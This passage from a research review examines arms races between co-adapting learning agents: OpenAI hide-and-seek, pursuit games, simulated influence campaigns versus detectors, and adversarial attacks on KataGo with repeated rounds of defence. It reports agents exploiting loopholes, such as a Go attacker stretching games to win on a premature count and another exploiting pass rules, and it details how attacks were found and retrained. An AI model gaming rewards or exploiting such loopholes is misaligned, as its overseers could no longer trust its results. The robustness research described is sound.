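The arena also affected how many phases appeared. Baker and colleagues tested this by removing sources of variety one after another while keeping the batch size constant.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
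| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

The researchers conclude that a varied environment helps new strategies to emerge. The table supports a narrower conclusion, since phases were missing only in the versions without walls. Walls add variety, but they also provide building material and places to hide, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered. In two of the versions without walls, the hiders went back to running away and used boxes as movable shields. Team size made no difference to the number of phases when there were walls. Without walls, teams of one to three went through four phases, compared with two for single agents.

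A simpler arena suggests that the rules about locks matter. It has one room in a corner, with fixed walls, and agents can lock boxes but not ramps. The hiders block the doors with boxes, the seekers use a ramp to climb in, and the hiders respond by taking the ramp inside before they block the doors. Baker and colleagues describe four phases here and no surfing. A seeker outside has no ramp for climbing onto a box. Being unable to lock ramps may have pushed the hiders towards a better defence, but the two arenas differ in too many other ways to be sure.

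Other details of the rules affected the speed of the race. The race took far more games when each agent had its own locks, which its teammates could not undo, or when the arena had fewer long boxes.

### When a penalty only slows a strategy down

Baker and colleagues also tried a game in which the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. Fifty pellets were spread over the middle of the arena. For each one the seekers collected, they gained 3 points and the hiders lost 3. The hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. Two hiders did the pushing while the third followed at a distance, ready to bring a box without blocking its teammates' way out. The designers had expected the hiders to build a large fort over as much of the food as possible.

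This version included a small penalty for hiders that came too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. Its purpose was to keep them near the food. The designers then varied the penalty, and the trap appeared every time:

| Penalty near the wall | Samples of play before the trap appeared |
|---|---|
| None | 35 billion |
| Only after the preparation phase | 70 billion |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion |

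With the penalty in force throughout, the hiders stayed in the middle and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner from a distance. No one had designed the penalty to prevent trapping, so this was not a failed attempt at moderation. But it shows that penalizing one step of a strategy can delay the strategy without eliminating it, as long as the agents can find another way to carry out that step.

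In a further variant, a small change in the size of one area did alter what the hiders learned. A new piece of food appeared somewhere in a central square each time the hiders ate one, so they needed a fort that covered the whole square. When the square's sides were a sixth of the arena's length, the hiders learned to build such a fort after 15 billion samples. With sides of a fifth, it took 45 billion. With sides of a quarter, they took the easier option of ignoring the food and building a small fort for themselves, although the rules still allowed the large one.

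### Is six the limit?

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the range of strategies in their arena is "inherently bounded" and will probably not go beyond six phases. This is plausible, because once the hiders have locked every ramp and box, the seekers have nothing left to use as a tool. But the researchers had expected the race to end after four phases, and small teams of hiders often fail to lock everything. In a seventh phase, for instance, a single hider could learn to manage with fewer locks.

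They also suggest that self-play in sufficiently complex environments could lead to open-ended growth in complexity. The experiment cannot show this, because growth in this arena appears to stop. It does suggest that designers can cap strategic escalation by limiting the available objects and actions, provided they know what those objects and actions make possible, which the designers of this arena did not.

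### How much three runs can show

The main result comes from three independent training runs, which is enough to show that such a race can happen, but not how often it would. Even if only 37% of all runs went through six phases, a random set of three would all do so about 5% of the time. Two other set-ups in the table also reached six phases, which adds some support, but all of these runs used the same simulator and training method, and nearly the same rules.

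Some parts of the result should generalize better than others. Ramps are useful mainly once there are forts to climb into, so forts would probably come first in any similar game. Box surfing depends on how this particular simulator handles forces, and changing that would remove it.

Baker and colleagues also compared their agents with others that had no opponent and were rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. Those agents moved boxes without apparent purpose, and moved them less when novelty depended on every detail of the scene. This is good evidence that competition contributed to the changes. To show that each phase caused the next, one would have to freeze one team at a certain phase and see whether the other stopped advancing.

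Neither Baker and colleagues nor OpenAI report any games with a human hider or seeker, so it is unknown whether a person could have found the hiders in their fort or outwitted a surfing seeker. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) includes robot hide-and-seek in which a simulated human controls the hider, but the game and agents are different. People took part in the OpenAI experiment only as designers, who changed the rules between rounds of training.

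### Replications and later versions

The closest replication is in *SRL* (2023), a paper about a system for training agents on thousands of processors. It used the same arena, network and training settings, and its agents went through the first four phases, ending with the ramp defence. They reached the fourth phase up to five times faster than in the original. The replication is not fully independent, since Yi Wu worked on both projects, and it did not extend to box surfing. Doubling the size of the arena nearly doubled the time needed to reach the fourth phase with the same computing resources. According to *SRL*, none of the public training systems its team tried could handle the experiment, and OpenAI had not released its own system or said how much computing power it had used. This helps to explain why there are so few replications.

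Wu also worked on *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which reproduced all four phases of the simpler one-room arena with half as many samples as ordinary self-play. The method saves situations from earlier games and starts new games from those where the estimated outcome is changing quickly or is uncertain. While the hiders are learning to build, for example, many games begin with a hider already close to a box.

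Chen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a chain of rock-paper-scissors rounds in which a player scores only by winning every round. With random play, the chance of winning ten in a row is 1 in 59,049, so the player almost never gets a reward to learn from. If training starts at the last round and works backwards, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds instead of exponentially. The cost of training can therefore fall quickly, which weakens the hope that it will keep such races in check.

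*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) changes so much of the original experiment that it is barely a replication. Its agents can fly like drones, the two sides use different learning algorithms, and the hiders train on four levels of increasing difficulty. It therefore provides little evidence about whether the original result was robust.

*AgentGarten* (2026) includes the most recent version, in which the agents are based on a pretrained model. One hider prepares the scene and then hands over to one seeker. The agents see only generated first-person images and act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each side reviews its own attempts and adds written lessons to a "playbook", which it uses in the next round. The hiders had built a shelter by round 4, after at most 20 games, and the seekers had used a ramp to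 cross a wall by round 10, after at most 50. In the 2019 experiment, shelters took about 25 million games and ramps about 100 million.

*AgentGarten* cautions against reading this as a direct comparison of efficiency, because the newer agents already knew what walls and ramps are for and only had to learn to use them in this world. They may also have seen descriptions of the OpenAI experiment in their training data. The figures come from a single recorded run, and the two milestones correspond to only the second and third of the original six phases. Still, if agents can reach these phases in dozens of games, a designer has far less time to notice a new strategy before the other side responds to it. The playbooks partly make up for this, since a person can read them between rounds, unlike lessons stored in a network's weights.

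## Other experiments in which both sides learn

Counts of moved boxes showed that the hide-and-seek agents' behaviour kept changing, but not whether the late agents could still beat the early ones. The same uncertainty arises whenever two sides learn together, because the win rate alone doesn't show whether both sides are getting better, repeating old strategies or making no progress. Some researchers have checked by testing agents against earlier opponents, while others have called their result an arms race without checking.

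### Playing against ancestors

*Tracking the Red Queen* (Cliff and Miller, 1995) proposed a direct test for simulated pursuit and evasion. The experimenter saves a copy of each side at every generation, or round of evolution or training, and later plays the current agents against their opponents' ancestors. The table gives invented figures for the share of games won by pursuers from generation 40.

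| Evaders from generation | Escalating | Circling | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 85% | 10% | 50% |
| 30 | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

During training, people normally see only the last row, which is the same in all three cases. Escalating pursuers win more often the older the evaders are. In the circling case, the evaders cycle through three styles every 30 generations. The pursuers still do well against the style of generation 30, but they have forgotten how to catch evaders from generation 20. Stalled pursuers win half their games against every generation because neither side has changed since generation 10. The experimenter should also play the current evaders against old pursuers, since one side may improve while the other circles.

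Passing this test shows what Simione and Nolfi call historical progress, but showing global progress requires opponents from outside the experiment. The test is also easier for agents that trained against their opponents' ancestors, because they have already practised against the opponents they face in it.

### The early record

In *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (1994), Karl Sims evolved both the bodies and the control systems of simulated creatures made of blocks. Pairs of creatures competed for a cube between them, and the winners were more likely to leave offspring. Some evolved to reach the cube quickly, and others to block the opponent or knock the cube away from it. This variety shows that the creatures adapted to one another, but a cycle of strategies could also have produced it.

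Floreano and Nolfi evolved small wheeled robots, a predator that could see farther and a prey that could drive faster. They had warned about cycling, and *MatrixWorld* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2023) credits their 1998 paper with a remedy, which is to evaluate each new policy against all past opponents. This reduced the cycling and allowed the robots' behaviour to become more complex. Simione and Nolfi later used predator and prey robots to test an algorithm that discards changes if they help against current opponents but hurt against others. They reported progress over many generations.

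### Training on old opponents

Sun and colleagues tested the same remedy with neural networks on a 40-by-40 grid. Eight pursuers chased 30 evaders and caught one by moving onto its square. The two sides took turns learning for 30 generations under each of three training schemes. In the first, each side trained only against the opponent's latest policy. In the second, the pursuers trained against all past evaders, while the evaders trained against only the latest pursuers. In the third, both sides trained against all past opponents.

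The researchers then played every generation of evaders against every generation of pursuers. When both sides had trained only against the latest opponent, the evaders' results against a given generation of pursuers rose and fell in cycles, as skills disappeared and came back. The cycling was milder when only the pursuers trained against past opponents. It disappeared when both sides did, and once evaders had learned to escape a given generation of pursuers, later evaders kept that skill. Sun and colleagues judged these patterns from charts of capture rates and did not calculate a measure of cycling.

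In runs of 30 generations, the swings in performance shrank and the race seemed to be settling, but in longer runs of about 100 generations the swings grew again.

The race helped the evaders more than the pursuers. Evaders that had trained in it did better against the full range of pursuers than evaders that had trained against random walkers or against well-trained pursuers that had stopped learning. Pursuers that had trained in it were not significantly better than those that had only chased random walkers. There may be little to learn about chasing in an open grid beyond what pursuers learn from random walkers, whereas an evader needs a good pursuer to practise against.

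In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the case for training on the past. They simulated two turbines in a row, where the front one leaves a wake of slower wind that reaches the rear one. A learned controller can turn the turbines slightly away from the wind to steer the wake aside. Its adversary falsifies the sensor readings, for example by changing the measured wind direction by up to 10 degrees. The controller's reward is the extra power the turbines produce compared with no steering, and the adversary's reward is the negative of this.

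They compared three ways of training the pair:

- each new controller trains only against the latest adversary
- each new controller trains against a random mix of all earlier adversaries and ordinary sensor noise
- the controller and adversary train at the same time

The best controller from the first method produced 7.9% more power than no steering, even against the adversary that hurt it most. In the same comparison, the worst results for two of the other controllers were losses of 32% and 39%. The controller with the 39% loss had trained on ordinary noise without any adversary. When one attack made the rear turbine appear to produce no power, that controller commanded turns so extreme that they would probably have broken a real turbine.

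However, training on the latest adversary did not produce steady improvement. Some generations lost the ability to handle ordinary noise or even accurate sensors, and some later ones regained it. Controllers that trained on all earlier adversaries did best under ordinary conditions in nearly every round, though they too eventually lost the ability to use accurate sensors. When the controller and adversary trained at the same time, progress stalled with the adversary ahead.

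The successful controller was the seventh in its line, and the researchers chose it because it had the best average score against a large collection of adversaries. Old opponents therefore played a part in its selection, though not in its training. Training that keeps losing earlier skills can still produce an excellent controller, which researchers can find if they save every controller and test each one widely. Using the same adversaries to choose a controller and to report its performance also inflates the reported score. Quick and colleagues warn that different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's chance events, would almost certainly give different results. Their experiment is weak evidence against training on past opponents, but it shows that such training is not always best.

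Keeping every old opponent takes more and more computation, so a designer has to decide which ones to keep. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing them in three games. In one game, a fast cat that cannot turn sharply chases a slower mouse that can. One method played candidates against the previous generation's opponents and kept those that posed different challenges, judged by which opponents did well against them. A simpler method chose candidates at random.

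The researchers then played the final cats from all methods against the final mice from all methods. With the tournament method, a typical collection of cats had at least one cat for each mouse that could catch it. With random choice, at least one mouse typically escaped every cat in the collection. Even the best individual cat failed against some mouse, so the protection came from having several cats with different weaknesses. This resembles the mixtures that game theory recommends. Using such a collection requires knowing which cat to send, or choosing at random and accepting some failures.

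### Uneven opponents

A race can also end because one side becomes too strong for the other to learn from. *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) introduces a game to study this. A spring joins two carts, each with a pole balanced on it. Each player tries to keep its own pole up while pulling or pushing the other cart until the other pole falls. When the players were equally strong, player 1's average score was 49.8, with individual games ranging from −877 to 920. Player 1 did much worse when limited to 30% of player 2's force.

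They compensated by changing how the weaker player learned. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy as if the opponent's policy were fixed. A *leader*, in the language of game theory, also allows for how the opponent, or *follower*, will respond. If θ₁ stands for the leader's parameters, θ₂ for the follower's and *J* for the leader's expected score, the leader follows the gradient

d*J*/dθ₁ = ∂*J*/∂θ₁ + (dθ₂\*/dθ₁)ᵀ × ∂*J*/∂θ₂

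where θ₂\* is the follower's best response. The first term is the direct effect of a change in the leader's policy, and the second is its effect through the follower's reply. An ordinary learner uses only the first term. With this rule, the player with 30% of the force averaged 4.57 points, and its scores ranged from −852 to 751, much like those in the equal game.

Equal scores do not show that either side is improving, because two poor players can also draw. Yang and colleagues tested skill more directly in a fencing game between two simulated robots. They compared 70 attackers against a strong hand-written defender that none had met in training. Most attackers had learned to attack rarely, because a failed attack loses points. The five best all came from training runs in which the defender was not the leader, and the top two came from runs in which the attacker was the leader. Those two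 had learned to lure the defender into an awkward arm position before striking, but other aggressive attackers did badly. Giving the attacker an advantage therefore allowed a richer contest but did not reliably produce one.

In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) studied what happens when one side doesn't learn. Four defenders at one end of a board with ten lanes fight off units that an attacker creates at the other end. The attacker chooses each unit's lane, speed, health, damage and other traits, and creating stronger units takes disproportionately more energy. In the main experiment both sides learned for 500 games, and Hill repeated the training 100 times. The table gives the share of games in which each tactic appeared.

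| | Both sides learn | Only the attacker learns | Only the defenders learn | Neither learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker places units at both edges | 94.0% | 13.7% | – | 10.3% |
| Attacker places one unit behind another | 98.2% | 21.2% | – | 6.7% |
| Defenders spread out | 92.6% | – | 13.2% | 0.8% |
| Defenders gather in one lane | 81.4% | – | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| Average game length in steps | 83 | 14 | 216 | 19 |

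Short games leave less time for tactics, but this explains only part of the difference. The attacker used its two tactics about four times as often per step when both sides had learned as when it had trained against random defenders. The contrast was much larger for the defenders, since they rarely spread out or gathered even in games of 216 steps.

Hill concludes that strategic growth stalls when one side stops adapting. But in these comparisons, the side that did not learn acted at random from the start, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a weak opponent from that of an unchanging one. A fairer test would train both sides, then freeze one and measure how much further the other develops.

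Hill's claim of an ongoing arms race is also less well supported than the numbers in the table. He argues that a cycle of tactics preserves old skills: flanking makes defenders spread out, which favours placing one unit behind another, which makes defenders gather. His chart of rising and falling survival times illustrates this pattern but does not show data from a run, and he did not play the final agents against earlier versions of their opponents. The tactic counts are also generous, because any two units created in succession in the same lane count as one behind the other, even if the front one is too weak to shield anything. The experiment shows that agents can learn simple tactics quickly when both sides learn, but it is too short to show a sustained race.

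### Language models as authors

Language models can take part in an arms race without changing their own weights, by rewriting the programs or instructions that compete. *Digital Red Queen*, by Anne and colleagues, describes Core War contests in which each new program competes against all the previous winners, which no longer change. The method keeps a varied set of candidates in each round to avoid settling on one style too soon. Because programs are selected for beating their ancestors, the ancestral test is part of the training, and a test of general progress needs programs from outside the lineage.

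Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, evolved "constitutions", which are ordered lists of plain-language rules that language-model agents follow. A language model proposes changes to the rules. Three Blue agents begin with rules for cooperating and three Red agents with rules for free-riding. In each of 20 rounds, the agents can put money into a shared pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally. They can also pay to punish one another. The two sides take turns revising their constitutions, each against the other's latest version.

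Over 30 generations, Blue's score rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and Red's from 0.177 to 0.782. Changing the multiplier to 1.2, 2.0 or 3.0 made little difference to the final scores. Kumar and colleagues call this an arms race that reaches equilibrium. They suggest that Red learned to contribute enough to avoid punishment and Blue learned that punishment was necessary.

The scores point more towards cooperation, since the two sides' combined score nearly tripled, which could not happen in a zero-sum game. The score for each side is

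*S* = 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*

where *P* is use of the pool, *V* is survival and *C* is free-riding within the side, all between 0 and 1. Nobody can die in this game, so *V* is always 1 and the highest possible score is 0.8. Both sides stopped improving just below the maximum. (The paper lists some Red scores slightly above 0.8 in a variant, which does not fit the formula.) In that variant, Red's only aim was to lower Blue's score, and it held Blue to about 0.20 in the generations that ran without errors. The reward determined whether punishment and free-riding gave way to shared gains or to lasting damage.

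In a second environment, the expected conflict never started. Two factions gathered materials for their own buildings and could also attack or steal from each other. Blue followed fixed rules, and Red's score depended only on its own performance. The two scores had a correlation of just 0.088, because Red had become a productive builder and had no reason to harm Blue. When Kumar and colleagues changed the target to the difference between the two scores, Red tried to get ahead but never overtook Blue, trailing by an average of 0.27.

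When both sides evolved under this target, their scores were almost equal on average. Kumar and colleagues did not play the final rules against earlier versions, so the near-equal scores could mean that both sides improved or that they went in circles. But when Red could see what all six agents did and Blue could see only its own three, Red led from the first generation and finished 0.415 ahead.

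Changing the rules of combat also put Red further behind. In the runs with fixed Blue rules, a lone attack originally succeeded 25% of the time. The researchers reduced this to 5% and gave attackers with an ally beside the target a 60% chance. Red's average deficit grew from 0.27 to 0.66. Joint attacks were more dangerous than before, so the change hurt Red only because its agents seldom managed to coordinate.

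Noise in the evaluation can also make a side lose an effective strategy. In one series, Red's only aim was to lower the score of a fixed Blue. When two test games decided whether a new constitution was better, Red became an effective attacker by generation 5, then became less effective and picked up productive rules that did nothing for its score. With five test games, it remained effective for all 30 generations. Red declined in the two-game version because the search failed to identify its best rules, though an observer might have thought the hostility had faded on its own. The main results all come from single runs with two test games, so they may have the same problem.

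### Influence campaigns and detectors

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, applied co-adaptation to covert state-backed influence campaigns on social media. Detectors usually train on accounts that a platform has already removed, which cannot respond to the detector. Tian and Rizoiu instead built simulated agents from records of such campaigns on Twitter and trained the agents and detectors in turn. Both sides sometimes trained against stored versions of their opponent or records of its past play. The researchers ran several games with different starting behaviour and goals, then trained one final detector on the resulting agents, from the easiest to the hardest to catch.

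| Detector's training | Adaptive agents missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 43% | 12% |
| One type of adaptive agent | 29% | 13% |
| All types, random order | 22% | 11% |
| All types, easiest first | 15% | 10% |

The final detector was also more accurate on real campaigns by actors absent from its training. This is stronger evidence than success against the agents it trained with, because no one had adapted those campaigns to suit the experiment. Tian and Rizoiu also froze the detector and trained new agents to evade it. It missed 18% to 23% of them, fewer than the other detectors they tested did. The attack lasted only 100 updates, and a longer one might have found more weaknesses.

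Agents that sought only audience reactions generally became easier to catch, because they developed habits that detectors already recognised. This limited the threat without any action by the detector. A real campaign would also try to avoid detection, and some of the simulated agents gained reactions while remaining hard to detect.

The experiment doesn't show how long the two sides would have kept escalating, because each game ended when the rewards and the detector's miss rate had been stable for two consecutive periods, or when it reached a fixed limit. In a longer run, a plateau might have ended, as happened in hide-and-seek.

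### What sustained races have in common

Memory of old opponents is the best-supported condition. It stopped the cycling in the grid pursuit, and it is built into *Digital Red Queen* and the detector experiment. It mainly preserves skills. If neither side discovers anything new, playing old opponents again will not change that, and the wind-farm results suggest that training against a broad mix of opponents can leave an agent less prepared for the strongest attack.

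Most of the evidence that the two sides should be evenly matched comes from races that failed when they were not. In the wind farm, training both sides at the same time left the adversary dominant, and Hill's agents learned very little from random opponents. Equal force matters less than whether each side can still affect the result by learning, as the weaker cart did once it had a better learning rule.

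The environment must also allow new strategies. Sun and colleagues point out that a pursuit game without tools will never produce tool use, however long the agents train. In the public goods game, the scoring formula set a limit that both sides nearly reached. Hill's attacker could choose from a vast number of possible units, but 500 games were too few to show whether this variety would sustain a race.

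None of these experiments varied all three conditions in the same game, so it is unclear which matters most. Designers control all three, but removing one does not necessarily calm a contest. Without memory, agents may cycle through the same strategies and remain just as hostile, and a large imbalance can end the race by leaving the stronger side dominant. A smaller environment limits the race more firmly, but it also rules out any useful skills that the missing parts would have allowed.

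## Attack and defence in Go

In Go, researchers started with a program that was already far stronger than any person, whereas most of the learners described so far started weak and improved together. The researchers trained opponents solely to beat the program, then trained the program to resist those opponents and attacked it again. They recorded each attacker's win rate, the compute used to train it and how much the defender searched before each move, so this arms race can be measured much more precisely than the one in hide-and-seek.

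### The game and the program

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last empty point touching it.

Sometimes a group grows into a ring around some enemy stones. If the enemy also surrounds the ring from outside, the two sides are in a race, and the ring's owner must capture the stones inside before the enemy fills the last empty points next to the ring. The owner should usually win easily, since the stones inside have very little room.

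KataGo, by David Wu, was the strongest open-source Go program when these experiments began. It learned through self-play, and its network has one output that suggests moves and another that estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo explores possible continuations one position at a time, and each step of this search is called a *visit*. With a single visit, it plays directly from the network's suggestions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the December 2023 version needs only 64 visits to exceed the highest rating any person has achieved. A weakness that persists at 4,096 or 65,536 visits is therefore not due to too little search.

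### Training a specialist adversary

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which they call the victim. Each attacker learns only from its own moves, because imitating the victim's moves would produce another ordinary Go player. It can run the victim's network on any position but cannot read the network's weights.

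The attacker also searches differently. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network, since the opponent is a copy of itself. A specialist adversary would get these predictions wrong, so it uses the victim's network wherever the victim is to move in the search. The faster version of this method takes the network's immediate suggestion, while the slower version reruns the victim's entire search each time. Against a victim with 8 visits, one attacker won 88% of games with the slower version and 15% with the faster one, so its success depended heavily on accurate predictions.

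An attacker that starts from a random network would lose nearly every game against KataGo at full strength. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against old, weak versions with little search, and moved it to harder opponents whenever its win rate passed a threshold. It could also learn something from defeats, because KataGo's training method has the network predict more than the winner, such as which player will own each point.

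Tseng and colleagues also tried starting an attacker from the network of KataGo, itself a strong player. Its win rate did not rise at all during 50 million training steps, while their other attackers had made clear progress by that point. Skill at Go seems to be a poor starting point for learning to exploit a Go program, though a longer run might have succeeded.

The first successful attacker exploited the scoring rules. Under the computer rules on which KataGo trained, the game ends when both players pass, and a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The attacker left a few stones in KataGo's territory and secured a small corner of its own. KataGo passed too early, the attacker passed in reply, and KataGo lost. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100, a processor made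 for AI, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing until passing can no longer affect the result. The rule barely reduced KataGo's playing strength. They then trained an attacker against the patched version, and this attacker learned the ring attack.

### The ring attack

The attacker places a small group where KataGo will surround it, then surrounds the ring of stones that KataGo forms. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but still rates its chance of winning as high even many moves after the ring is lost.

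The ring attack won over 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and 72% at ten million. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attack took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later revised this to 10% because they estimated that training KataGo took 21,681 GPU-days, up from the earlier figure of just over 15,000.

The attacker beats KataGo but loses to most amateurs, whom KataGo beats. This is a cycle at the very top of the skill scale, where Czarnecki and colleagues expected few. The ring attack also works against at least five other strong Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so the weakness is not just a flaw in KataGo's code.

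### Training on known attacks

Wu began defending KataGo in December 2022. He wrote down board positions based on the ring attack, and KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from them. Online players found more versions of the attack, and Wu added positions from these too, until a few tenths of a percent of self-play games began from such positions. By May 2023, KataGo was winning 94.1% of games against the original attacker even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

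Researchers then retrained the attacker. The table shows how successive versions of KataGo did against attackers trained to beat them. The last column gives the compute used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the victim.

| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
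| June 2022, no defence | ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| June 2022, no defence | ring | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo plays a needless move that lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position, so the recapture is illegal. A group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead then survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden points. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the experiments, KataGo's developer described the gift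 as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which is why extra search fixes it more easily than the ring weakness.

While learning this attack, the program also learned to prolong its games with repeated captures and recaptures until they reached the 900-move limit, which could have let it win on a premature count. At one stage, 59% of its training games ended this way. The share fell to 22% when Tseng and colleagues scored all such games as losses, and to zero when they scored them as worse than the heaviest ordinary defeat. The penalty near the wall in hide-and-seek had only delayed the behaviour it discouraged, but the Go penalty applied to the outcome itself, so the program could not get the same benefit another way.

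In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero at 512 visits, and the ring attack's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, starting from the one that had beaten the May 2023 version. After 293 more GPU-days of training, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo by then, it won most of its games even at 65,536 visits.

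### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's defence relied on people to supply positions and made up a tiny part of KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues wanted to know whether a more thorough defence could leave no attack that worked. Starting with the undefended KataGo from June 2022 and the original ring attacker, they trained the two in turn for nine rounds.

In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. Training continued until the defender's win rate against the attacker stopped rising. The researchers then froze the defender and retrained the attacker against it, giving the defender more search as the attacker improved.

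| Round | Defender's training (GPU-days) | Attacker's training (GPU-days) | Most visits the attacker faced in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Defence took far less compute than attack, at 282 GPU-days in total compared with 5,114. Each new defender soon beat the attacker it was training against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, though it seldom reached 100%. The attackers had more trouble, progressing to defenders with 1,024 visits in the first two rounds but never getting past 64 visits in rounds 5 to 8.

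Although the defence might have seemed to be winning in the middle rounds, the ninth attacker beat every defender in the series, including the ones that earlier attackers had difficulty beating. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the earlier attackers' training had got stuck refining the first trick that partly worked. The compute figures in the table are an inconsistent measure of difficulty, because the researchers had no fixed rule for when to stop training an attacker. They think they could have saved 420 GPU-days in round 4 by choosing a better sequence of opponents.

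This race does pass the test of playing against ancestors. With at least 16 visits, each side generally beat all earlier versions of the other. The defenders' training data included games from every previous round, though the researchers hadn't planned this. The attackers' data lost its old games each round, yet the attackers could still beat old defenders, probably because a trick that works on a newer version usually works on its predecessors too.

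The attacks changed over the rounds, but every one involved a ring. In round 2, the attacker made a very large group inside the ring. In rounds 4 to 6, it claimed an area and then let the defender invade, so that the defender's own stones cut off the inner group. In the last round, the inner group was a small diamond. A person who knows how to handle one of these attacks will find the others no harder.

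The ninth defender had no training against the ninth attacker, which won 59% of their games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The attacker's compute share was 26% if the defender's compute includes all the earlier attackers, which the defender needed for practice. The share was 33% if the defender's compute includes only KataGo's original training and the nine rounds of defence.

The defence also made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. The ninth defender lost 66% of its games against the undefended version when both used 4,096 visits, but it was still clearly superhuman.

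### Attackers from outside the series

To test for global progress, Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had not played the intermediate defenders. One started from an early version of the original attacker, from before it learned to make rings. Trained with less than 5% of the ninth defender's compute, it won 81% of games against that defender at 512 visits. It had independently learned to make rings, although its method looked different from those of the other attackers. It led the defender to build a large ring held together partly by pairs of stones with a gap between them, then threatened to cut through one of the gaps. The defender could have saved the ring by capturing any of several exposed stones. Instead it closed the gap, and the attacker captured the entire ring.

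The other attacker began from the finished ring attack. It won 91% of games at 512 visits with 9% of the defender's compute.

Both attackers used 600 visits, slightly more than the defender. But the first still won 13% of games without searching, and the second did as well with 64 visits as with 600. The extra search therefore can't explain most of their success.

The two new attackers' win rates fell to 4% and 5% when the defender had 4,096 visits. More training might have helped, but the progress of such attackers is hard to predict. The original ring attacker improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a method that worked against deep search. The new attackers could have been close to a similar discovery or permanently stuck.

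### Changing the network

The weakness may come from the type of network that KataGo and the other programs used. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer, so information from one side of a large ring must pass through many layers to reach the other. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network learned a local method for judging whether a group would survive, and that this method failed on larger groups.

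Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a new Go program based on a vision transformer, a type of network that divides the board into small patches and lets each patch use information directly from every other patch in each layer. The program learned entirely from its own games, and the researchers estimate that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits.

The transformer was vulnerable too. The original ring attacker, which had never played it before, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Even these few wins are evidence of the vulnerability, because that attacker is too weak at ordinary Go to beat such a program by normal play. After retraining, an attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The retraining took 409 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters of the 563 used to train the transformer. The experiment therefore shows that the weakness exists in a transformer, but unlike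 the attacks on KataGo, it doesn't show that someone could exploit it with a small fraction of the compute used to train the victim.

The transformer had only 16 layers, and a deeper one might do better. But if too few layers were the problem, rings should be easier to judge on small boards, where everything is closer together. The attack still worked on a 13×13 board, and the researchers constructed a position on an 11×11 board that the transformer misjudged. The transformer also became more vulnerable as it became a stronger player, as did a small convolutional network that the researchers trained for comparison.

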